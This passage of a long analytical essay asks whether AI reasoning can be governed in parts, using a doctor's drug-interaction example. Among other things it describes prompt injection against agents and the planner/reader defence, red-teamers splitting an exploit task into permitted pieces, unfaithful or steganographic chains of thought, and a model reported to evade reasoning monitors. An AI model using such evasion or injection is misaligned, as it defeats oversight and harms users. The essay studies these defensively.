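The research organisation Ought developed this idea under the name factored cognition, which means breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment in which someone has 15 minutes to answer a hard question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives at once. Together, the copies can add 25 hours of work. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, the total can pass 2,500 hours, although nobody works longer than 15 minutes and most copies never learn the original question.

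Ought wanted people to supervise each step of the reasoning instead of judging only the final result, and it considers factored cognition a prerequisite for making language models' reasoning explicit enough to supervise. Early tests were small but encouraging. In one, Ought showed each participant a single step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps, and the participants could still tell some valid arguments from invalid ones. EleutherAI, an open research group, broke arithmetic problems into steps for GPT-3, an early language model that was bad at arithmetic, and the model's performance improved greatly.

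The doctor's question might split into four steps (the numbers are invented):

| Step | Who answers | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospital group's model | Above what blood level does the heart medicine disturb the heart's rhythm? | 2.0 micrograms per litre |
| 2 | A public model | How does the body clear the heart medicine? | Almost entirely through one liver enzyme |
| 3 | The drug maker's model | How much does the new drug slow that enzyme? | It halves the enzyme's activity |
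| 4 | The doctor's model | Given these answers, is the new drug safe for a patient at 1.6 micrograms per litre? | Not at the current dose, because the level would rise to about 3.2 |

If the enzyme clears nearly all of the medicine and works at half speed, the blood level from the same daily dose settles at about twice as high, which is why step 4 goes from 1.6 to 3.2.

Step 3 meets all the conditions for a governed part. Everyone can see which call it is. The drug maker can change its model or switch it off without altering anyone else's. Because the model runs on the drug maker's own computers, the company can refuse to answer a rival's question and nobody can overrule it. Only a summary of the trial results leaves those computers, much like the limited exchange between parts in Simon's nearly decomposable systems. The thought "the heart medicine will build up" is now a sentence at a known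 step instead of a pattern in the residual stream.

This works only if the contributors' knowledge stays out of any shared weights. If one model trained on both sets of data answered all four questions, every call could draw on everything the model had learned, and the hospital group's step could use the trial results without anyone noticing. The drug maker therefore needs its own model, or needs to keep the trial results in documents that only its own calls can read.

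Someone also has to choose the questions, which raises Fodor's problem again. In the example of the patient's grapefruit juice, the doctor would need a fifth step, and knowledge that nobody asks about never reaches the step that needs it. An undivided model could make the connection as soon as the word "grapefruit" appeared in its context.

### What separate contexts gain and cost

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of such a split in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They worked at Anthropic with a model from the time of Claude 1.3, so their figures are out of date, but the comparison is still instructive.

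In their method, the model first writes a list of subquestions. Separate calls to the model answer the ones that don't depend on others, and each call is given only its own subquestion. The model then fills these answers into the remaining subquestions and repeats the process until it signals that it has enough information. A last call answers the original question from the collected results. For example, to find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, one call returns 1996 for The Shins, another returns 2004 for Paramore, and the last call answers yes.

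The researchers compared this with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote subquestions and answers in a single context. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tests.

The researchers studied faithfulness, the extent to which written reasoning reflects the reasoning that actually produced the answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so they used indirect tests. In one, they inserted a mistake into a step of the model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the final answer rarely changes, the model is probably not relying on what it wrote. In another, the user's message suggested a wrong answer. The researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning, so if the model followed it, the reasoning had left out something that affected the answer.

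| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Accuracy was 4.2 points lower with separate contexts than with the chain of thought, but still above the 79.7% the model scored when it was given the same worked examples and answered at once. With separate contexts, the model's answers depended much more on the written steps, and the suggestion did less than half as much damage, probably because the calls that answered the subquestions didn't include it. Writing subquestions in one context made the model rely more on its steps but didn't protect it from the suggestion.

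The last call is a weak point because it received the original question, including the suggestion, and could still ignore answers that didn't fit. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found subquestions that made no sense on their own, which the model sometimes asked again instead of rewording. In the doctor's case, a call that had not seen the level could not usefully answer "Is that level dangerous?" Since the same model answered every subquestion, the experiment shows how separate contexts affect reasoning but not how well separately owned knowledge combines.

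### Separating the planner from the reader

Security researchers reached a similar design for another reason, which was to defend against prompt injection. Language models increasingly act as agents that read emails or web pages and then send messages or run programs. An attacker can hide instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent may follow them. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe a defence with two models, which they credit to the programmer Simon Willison. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but can't use tools.

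Suppose the doctor asks an agent to send the patient's latest blood result to the pharmacist. The planner sees only this request and writes a short program:

1. Find the latest blood-test letter in the inbox and store it as "letter".
2. Ask the reader for the blood level in "letter" and store it as "level".
3. Send "level" to the pharmacist.

Ordinary software runs the program and fills in the stored values, which the planner never sees. If someone has hidden a sentence in the letter telling the agent to send the whole patient file elsewhere, the sentence can't change the plan, because the planner wrote it before anyone opened the letter. But the sentence could still make the reader return a false blood level, since the split protects only the choice of actions and not the content that passes through them.

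CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds a layer of rules. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), its software records where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every use of a tool. The same survey reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for text-based agents, with comparable task performance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL treats the language model as a black box. This is its main appeal to anyone who doubts that engineers will ever find or build cleanly separated parts inside the network.

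The design has greater drawbacks when the planner can't predict what the agent will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Because the planner can't see the screen, it has to write instructions for everything that might appear there. The average plan had 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with about 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. About half of each plan was fallback code that a given run never used. With this design, the strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance, although some smaller open models improved by up to 19%.

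Another design lets the reader send the planner a restricted summary so that the planner can adapt. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that such a summary often leaves out too much, because it has to compress everything the reader saw. The drug maker would have the same problem, because its sentence about the enzyme compresses a whole set of trials. If the drug slows the enzyme much more in elderly patients, the sentence "it halves the enzyme's activity" could mislead the doctor.

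CaMeL separates the right to act from access to data, which is different from separating two contributors' knowledge. But its record of where data came from would be useful in a federation. Software could mark the answer to step 4 as coming from both the hospital group and the drug maker, and release it only if both allow that use, which would give them joint authority over the combined thought. The label would be crude, however, because it would be based on which texts went into a call. It would include the drug maker even if the model had ignored the drug maker's answer.

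### Whether the written steps are the thinking

If each sentence in a model's chain of thought were a real step of its reasoning, an authority could govern single sentences instead of whole model calls.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested which sentences in a model's chain of thought determine its answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1, and chose ten hard maths problems that the smaller model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they collected one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, which averaged 144 sentences.

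For each sentence S, they had the model write the rest of the reasoning 100 times with S in place, and 100 times from just before S, so that it could write a different sentence T instead. They kept the runs in which T differed from S in meaning and compared the final answers:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of final answers with S, and p(A′ | T ≉ S) is the distribution with a different sentence in its place. D_KL measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 if they are identical. Suppose the model answers correctly in 90% of runs with S and 50% without it, and its wrong answer is always the same. The importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

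In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started with a shortcut, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model turned to converting the number to decimal (419,430) and then to binary, which gives the correct answer of 19. The chance of a correct answer rose sharply there. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, did not detect the sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the calculation that the sentence started.

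Across the 20 chains of thought, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered most. Sentences that recalled facts or did calculations mattered less, although they made up over half of the text. This makes it harder to divide the thinking between the two contributors. "The new drug halves the enzyme's activity" plainly belongs to the drug maker, but "I should check how the body clears the heart medicine" may affect the answer more and belongs to neither of them. The main analyses used one fairly small model and ten maths problems, and Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary.

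A sentence can also affect the answer without describing how the model reached it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which calls for its own test:

- In post-hoc rationalisation, the model has in effect settled on the answer and then writes a plausible justification. Researchers add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions it.
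- In scaffolding, the model needs to write the words in order to compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers alter or remove parts of the text and check whether performance suffers as expected.
- In steganography, the exact wording carries hidden content. Researchers paraphrase the text and check whether performance drops.

Research on older and newer models has repeatedly found rationalisation, including Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding any cues. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions with different arguments each time, for example agreeing both that drug A leaves the body faster than drug B and that drug B leaves it faster than drug A. Models trained to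 reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) found that the models it tested depended much more on seeing the final answer in the prompt than on the reasoning steps, and had great difficulty deducing the answer from the steps alone.

The text's reliability also varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, according to research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026). One study in that review found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but it tested only hints from the user, on a single exam.

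### Recent models write less of their reasoning down

The newest evidence is less favourable. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks without any chain of thought. The technology news site The Stack quotes the company as saying that Astra often writes shorter or nearly empty chains of thought. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says it did not intend this change. OpenAI also reports that Astra could evade monitoring of its written reasoning in adversarial tests, though the company has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text.

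Other developers report mixed results. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as legible and informative but harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Anthropic's audits keep finding unfaithful reasoning, although its more powerful models do better on faithfulness. Davies and Bearman audited what all three companies publish and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. The companies also use different methods, so nobody can say which model's written reasoning is the most reliable.

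Customers often can't read a model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's interface returns summaries of the reasoning, and Anthropic's most powerful models omit the reasoning by default. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested its monitors on summaries for three Claude models because the interface didn't return the full text. A drug maker that uses such a model through its provider's interface would be governing a summary of the chain of thought, which is one step further from the computation. The companies withhold the full text partly because competitors could use it to train their own models.

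These problems are worst when someone tries to govern the reasoning inside a single call. Text that passes between separate calls is more dependable, because the next call has nothing else to work from. The doctor's model at step 4 can't use unpublished trial results that the drug maker's model didn't send. Its inputs are known even if its explanation is unfaithful. If the contributors worry that the wording carries hidden content, they can have software accept only a number from a fixed range. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest this restriction for outputs that might contain injected instructions. Step 3 would then return only "50%".

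### Reasoning that never becomes words

Even between steps, a model doesn't have to use words. In a design known as Coconut, the software doesn't turn the last layer's vector into a token but feeds the vector itself back in as input for the next step. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the loop as

h_t = F(E(x), e_1, …, e_t), and e_(t+1) = g(h_t)

Here x is the question, E(x) is its numerical form, F is the network, and h_t is the vector F produces at step t, which researchers call a latent thought. The function g either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned conversion. After a fixed number of steps, the model goes back to writing tokens and gives its answer. Training starts from written reasoning and replaces more and more of it with latent thoughts.

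The motive for reasoning in vectors instead of tokens is efficiency, and possibly better reasoning. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that choosing a token commits the model to one next step, whereas a vector can in principle hold several candidate steps at once. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes as a hypothesis the idea that such models explore several paths in parallel.

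If the contributors used such a model for step 4, the thought "the heart medicine will build up" would pass from one step to the next as a list of numbers. They could still control which texts entered the call and whether to release the answer, but they would have no sentences to read in between. They could learn about the reasoning in between only from the surveys that look for unspoken reasoning in activations.

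No company has confirmed that it uses fully latent reasoning in a leading model, according to Davies and Bearman, although they see competitive reasons to adopt it. The question arose with OpenAI's Astra because of press reports that it is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Kahn (2026) covered experts' concerns in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor*. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design, and says that changes to the architecture did not cause the decline in Astra's written reasoning. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka considers looping "just a tiny architectural tweak". He cites Nanbeige 4.2, an open model whose developers found that more than two passes brought hardly any further gain. A model with two passes still writes words,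 though it can do somewhat more computation before each one.

### The smallest call

Supporters of this view concede that each call contains an undivided thought. They can make the calls smaller, but even a call that returns a single token uses the full stack of layers. Suppose a clinic supplied 200 of the patients in the drug maker's trials and now wants to withdraw their data. Step 3 can't separate the influence of those patients from that of the others, because one model learned from all of them. The drug maker would have to retrain the model without that data, or give the clinic its own model and step.

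Smaller calls also have less information to work with. For example, separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points in 2023, and agents that can't look at the screen perform half as well. More steps also create more opportunities for separately decided answers to contradict each other. Contributors therefore face a trade-off between how finely they can divide authority and how well the system reasons, and nobody has measured it for contributors with private knowledge.

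In simple cases, the contributors can avoid the undivided thought at step 4 by replacing the model with ordinary software that multiplies 1.6 by 2 and compares the result with 2.0. Anyone could inspect that rule, and both contributors could approve it in advance. But the rule works only because someone already knows how the facts fit together. For a patient with failing kidneys who takes four other medicines, nobody has written such a rule. A model would have to combine the answers, and the hospital group and the drug maker would have to share authority over that step or leave it to the doctor.

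## The view that the model should stay whole and only authority over it be divided

No matter how the doctor's question reaches a model, somebody has to combine the facts, and the contributors have to agree on who may have the result. One view is that they need only this agreement. A company can require two signatures on every large cheque without dividing its bank account. Likewise, if the hospital group and the drug maker could decide together which questions a model answers, they could let it answer the doctor but not the rival, without anyone having to find out which parameters hold the trial results.

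The model's reasoning would also stay intact, because every permitted question would run through the full network, avoiding the loss of accuracy that separate contexts cause. The contributors would need to divide authority over both the model's use and its custody. AI companies already divide authority over the use of some of their most capable models.

### One set of weights, several levels of access

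Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two models have the same weights. Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards block risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives it only to organisations and individuals it has vetted.

For cybersecurity, a probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to the subject. A separate language model then judges the conversation, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block it. When a conversation is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces, so Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The ability is still in Fable's weights. With the safeguards off, Fable produced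 a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in a version of the Firefox browser, in a test environment without some of the browser's defences.

Probing also requires much less of the network than ablation does. A direction that predicts a subject well may be useless for switching off a function, as in Saha and colleagues' networks, but it is good enough to detect the subject.

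Anthropic can also change what different users can do with a model without retraining it. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) announced three tiers of access for security professionals. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad*, the first covers defensive work such as incident response, the second adds simulated attacks on systems that the organisation has permission to test, and the third is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic tried 50 offensive scenarios on Claude Opus 5.5. The defensive tier blocked 46 of them at some point, while the second tier blocked none and the model completed 34. Anthropic ran this test itself, but the results show how much the rules around one model can matter.

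Anthropic kept this arrangement in its next release. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, again describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new Fable blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. By December, Anthropic had opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams on Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

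Anthropic doesn't rely only on access rules. While training the 5.2 models, it limited their gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models, so the limits apply even to vetted customers.

OpenAI uses a similar mixture for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at the "Critical" level of its cybersecurity scale. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers gets access to the model's advanced cyber abilities first, followed by Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and later detection of abuse. In its tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was also trained so that it can refuse a wider range of requests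 from users flagged as high risk. The same weights therefore behave differently for different accounts.

In November, OpenAI began giving its most trusted users a different model, not only looser settings. Duncan Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes a version of Astra that the company trained specifically for authorised security research. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that it went first to a limited number of customers who test systems by attacking them. OpenAI says the new model beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

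### Harmless-looking questions and a single gatekeeper

Safeguards that judge traffic can miss a harmful goal spread over several harmless requests. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no jailbreak that worked everywhere, and no way to get a complete exploit from Fable alone. But in ten sessions the testers split a task into pieces that Anthropic's rules allow, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a test for a fix. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, so Fable may have added little.

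The drug maker has more to lose, because no weaker model has its trial results. Its rival could use factored cognition against the filter by asking which enzymes a molecule of a certain shape would slow, then by how much, then in which patients. Each question would look like ordinary pharmacology.

One company also holds the weights, writes the rules and can change them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the company has given the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland access to its cyber models. That access doesn't give the agencies a say over who else gets the models. The closest thing to a second authority is the US government, which reviews applications for Anthropic's top tier with the company, according to ENTER.CO. If the hospital group ran the shared model this way, the drug maker would have to trust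 it not to loosen the safeguards. To avoid relying on that trust, the two would have to divide custody of the model as well as authority over it.

### A secret that takes two to read

Secret sharing splits a number into pieces, called shares, so that a quorum can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

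Suppose the secret is 6, and the hospital group, the drug maker and a regulator will each hold a share. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock numbered 0 to 10, so 11 becomes 0 and 14 becomes 3. Someone picks a random slope, here 4, and calculates the three shares as 6 + 4x for x = 1, 2 and 3. A second secret, 3, gets its own random slope, 2.

| Holder | Share of 6 | Share of 3 | Sum of the two shares |
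|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group (x = 1) | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Drug maker (x = 2) | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Regulator (x = 3) | 7 | 9 | 5 |

Any two holders can recover the first secret. For example, the hospital group and the drug maker can subtract the hospital group's share from the drug maker's to find the slope, 3 − 10 = −7, which is 4 on this clock. Going back one step from the hospital group's share gives the secret, 10 − 4 = 6. The hospital group can't do this alone. For every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope would give it a share of 10, so it learns nothing about the secret from its share.

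Multiparty computation lets the holders calculate with shared numbers without reassembling them. To add the two secrets, each holder adds its own shares, which gives the last column. If the hospital group and the drug maker combine their results, 4 and 10, they find a slope of 6 and a secret of 4 − 6 = −2, or 9 on this clock. They have learned the sum without anyone revealing the 6 or the 3.

Multiplication is harder because multiplying two lines gives a parabola, which two points don't determine. The holders have to exchange messages to get back to a line. A neural network mostly multiplies weights by activations, and after the first layer both are secret, so a large model would run much more slowly this way than on one company's computers.

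In return, no single holder could run or copy the model, so the contributors would get the enforceable authority that a discovered part of a network lacks. One weak point is that whoever deals out the shares has seen the whole secret. The others must either trust that party to delete its copy or keep the model split into shares from the start of training.

The three parties must also agree on a quorum. If any two can run the model, the hospital group and the regulator can overrule the drug maker. If all three must take part, each has a veto, but the model stops for everyone when one of them leaves. Either way, the same quorum applies to every request, whether or not it concerns the drug maker's compound.

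### A quorum that follows the thought

Ben Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* (2026), proposes a quorum that depends on what the system is thinking about. Goertzel is an AI researcher who leads work on SingularityNET, a decentralised AI network. He is concerned with theft rather than contributors' rights, and wants to stop anyone from copying part of such a network, removing its beneficial goals and building a dangerous system from it.

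Goertzel's system, Hyperon, includes a logic engine that applies rules to uncertain statements. Each step is easy for a computer, but choosing which of the many possible steps to take next is hard. Goertzel calls this inference control. The system would learn a policy for making these choices from records of which ones worked before, in fields as different as biology and finance. He regards the combined policy as the most valuable part, since a copy that had learned from only one field would reason less well.

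Under his proposal, the network never stores this policy in one place:

1. It splits the policy into secret shares on many computers.
2. Ordinary reasoning runs without encryption, at full speed.
3. At an important choice, a group of computers uses multiparty computation to apply the policy.
4. The computation reveals only the next action, such as requesting a premise, merging two conclusions with given weights, or refusing.

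Goertzel wants the group in step 3 to match the sources the thought needs. He writes Γ(q, x_t) for the set of coalitions that may activate a step, where q is the task and x_t is the state of the reasoning. A harmless question might need no quorum. A task that draws on biology, chemistry and security might need trusted computers from each of those fields, plus independent validators.

To find the right group, he separates the computers that only appear in the log of a piece of reasoning from those that its conclusion depends on. He says the reasoning has "essential laterality" of at least k if removing any set of fewer than k essential sources makes it unlikely to reach the same conclusion again. Taken literally, this definition makes k = 2 and k = 10 the same test, because a conclusion that fails without one source also fails without several. He probably means that no group of fewer than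 k sources can reach the conclusion by itself.

In the doctor's case, a question about heart medicines alone would need only the hospital group's agreement. To reach the thought "the heart medicine will build up", the system would have to combine "the new drug halves the enzyme's activity" with "the enzyme clears the heart medicine" and the safe blood level, which would need the drug maker's agreement as well. That thought would then belong to neither contributor alone.

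This works only if the reasoning consists of explicit logical steps with recorded premises. A transformer has no list of premises for an intermediate result, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. The contributors could approximate the design by dividing the work among separate calls, but an ordinary call would still have to combine the answers. Even with explicit logic, someone has to determine which sources a conclusion depends on before the system reaches it, so grapefruit juice would be left out of the quorum for the same reason it was left out of the list of questions.

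Goertzel also argues that the protection need not make the system much less capable. He says there are many good ways to reason, so designers can choose the hardest to copy among those within a small margin ε of the best, and lose at most ε in capability. The arithmetic is correct, but the protection works only if some method within that margin is hard to copy, and he hasn't shown that one is. He reports no working system, speed measurements or attempted attacks, and describes the mathematics as just getting started. The design would run on a blockchain that his own organisation is developing.

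### Permitted questions and imitated answers

Goertzel acknowledges several limits. The cryptography does not stop an authorised coalition from asking a harmful question. Someone who creates enough fake members can reach a quorum, and a single debugging log containing the policy in readable form would undo the protection. The network is also vulnerable early on, before it has accumulated much worth protecting.

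Goertzel considers imitation the main remaining attack. An attacker can train another system to reproduce the first system's outputs, which is called distillation. This already happens to ordinary models. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says that others distil Claude on an industrial scale and that the copies can have its abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic also says that its newest protections cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Goertzel would limit and audit queries, and make the policy depend on constantly changing conditions so that an imitation soon goes out of date.

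That last defence wouldn't help the drug maker, because its compound's effect on the enzyme doesn't change. The secret may be a single number, which one correct answer would reveal.

The drug maker also can't limit its agreement to its own contribution. Suppose the rival asks the shared model how to dose one of its own drugs in elderly patients. The question doesn't mention the drug maker's compound, so no filter would block it and the drug maker would have no reason to withhold its share. But if the model learned from the trial results how elderly patients react when this enzyme slows down, those results improve the rival's answer. The drug maker can allow the whole model to run or stop it, but it can't ask for the answer the model would have given without the trial results, as it could if they sat in a removable module.

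## Whether reasoning can be separated or only knowledge

Even if the trial results were stored in a removable module, as in GRAM or *FlexOlmo*, the module would separate only knowledge. Answering the doctor's question also requires combining two facts, and neither method controls where in the network that happens.

The five views first disagree about whether reasoning can be separated or only knowledge can. If reasoning comes in separable parts, as knowledge sometimes does, each contributor could govern the reasoning about its own subject. If it doesn't, contributors can govern their knowledge separately but have to share whatever combines it. Fodor argued that the systems that form beliefs in the mind are not modular, which supports the second answer. Experiments that follow an intermediate result through a language model's layers now provide more direct evidence for such models.

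### An inference in two steps

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". To do this, it has to identify the animal and then look up its number of legs. Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions a spider. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a pattern for "spider" in the residual stream partway through the layers. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant" and let the later layers run as usual, the model answered "6".

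The changed answer shows that a later step used "spider" as its input. Finding the pattern alone would not show this, because a network can contain readable information that it doesn't use, as Saha and colleagues' motion and colour networks did.

According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) had already traced hidden inferences in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a federation, it matters whether an intermediate result reaches only the step that needs it or much of the rest of the network too, and the newer study tests this as well.

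### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For every layer, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream at one token would alter the final layer's residual stream at that token and at all later ones. They averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 texts:

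J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, t′ is the same token or a later one, and E is the average. To read an activation, they apply

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The function norm rescales the vector, and then W_U, the matrix the model uses after its last layer, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

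Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. In the final layer, the first number favours "legs" and the second favours "spider", but the layers in between tend to swap the two. If researchers read an early activation of (2, 0) as though it were in the final layer, they would get "legs". Multiplying by J_ℓ first turns it into (0, 2), which gives "spider". An older method, the logit lens, omits this correction, so it works best in late layers.

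An activation has some effects that are specific to the text it appears in. Averaging over unrelated texts removes these effects and leaves the words that the activation generally makes available.

The article on Hugging Face repeats the reading part of the experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. Given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the word "spiders" enters the J-lens list at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it at the top at layer 25. The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

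The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions together could describe any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only combinations of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The activations that such combinations can produce make up what they call the J-space. In the middle layers, where it seems to operate, the J-space never explains more than 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions would explain.

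The J-space is not a subspace in Saha and colleagues' sense, so engineers can't give it its own block of coordinates and set that block to zero. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache point out in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that its directions run through the same units that carry everything else.

### Naming, holding and calculating

To test what the J-space does, Gurnee and colleagues mostly swapped one word's direction for another's. They measured how strongly the activations pointed along each direction, exchanged the two values, and left the part of the activations at right angles to both unchanged.

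In a test of whether the model could report its thoughts, it had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". After the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby".

They then checked whether any pattern for a concept would work as well as one in the J-space. They built a vector for each concept from the activations that prompts about it produce, without using the lens, and split the vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The table compares swaps along each part in the naming test and in 90 questions that need an unspoken intermediate step.

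| What the researchers swapped | Share of the vector's variance | New item among the model's top five answers | Two-step answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | n/a | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | About 6–15% | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | About 85–94% | 5% | 28% |

The remainder makes up most of the vector but had little effect on the answers, and even that effect came mainly through the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their original levels, the remainder changed no answers in the naming test and 6% in the two-step test. Looking for the largest pattern is therefore an unreliable way to find a thought, since the smaller part of the vector mattered more here.

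Longer calculations happen in stages. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, without writing any steps. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reaches the top of the lens's list about 70% of the way through the layers, 42 a little later, and 49 only in the final layers. The model might handle the doctor's question in much the same way, moving from "halves the enzyme's activity" to "the heart medicine will build up" and then to a warning.

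The model can also hold something in the J-space when told to. Gurnee and colleagues told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Halfway through "crookedly", "orange" topped the list at several layers. When they told it to evaluate 3² − 2 instead, the list moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven" while the model kept copying the sentence.

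Keeping a concept out is harder. Concepts appeared less often with prompts to ignore them than with prompts to think about them, but still more often than with prompts that didn't mention them, where the rate was close to zero. A drug maker that relied on a prompt instruction such as "disregard the unpublished compound" would probably bring the compound into the J-space.

Deleting the concept from the J-space could make matters worse. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe a test that they suggested and Gurnee and colleagues ran. A passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implies France without naming it, and the model must name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early part of the J-space's range of layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but the model failed to avoid the word about five times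 as often. In that test, the model needed a representation of the forbidden word to avoid it. If the same holds for a compound, removing the compound's direction from those layers might make a model told to keep it secret more likely to reveal it.

### Fluent text without the J-space

The experiments so far changed one concept at a time. For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens directions at each token and removed them from the activations across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the intact model was about to write, so that they would remove the reasoning but not the answer.

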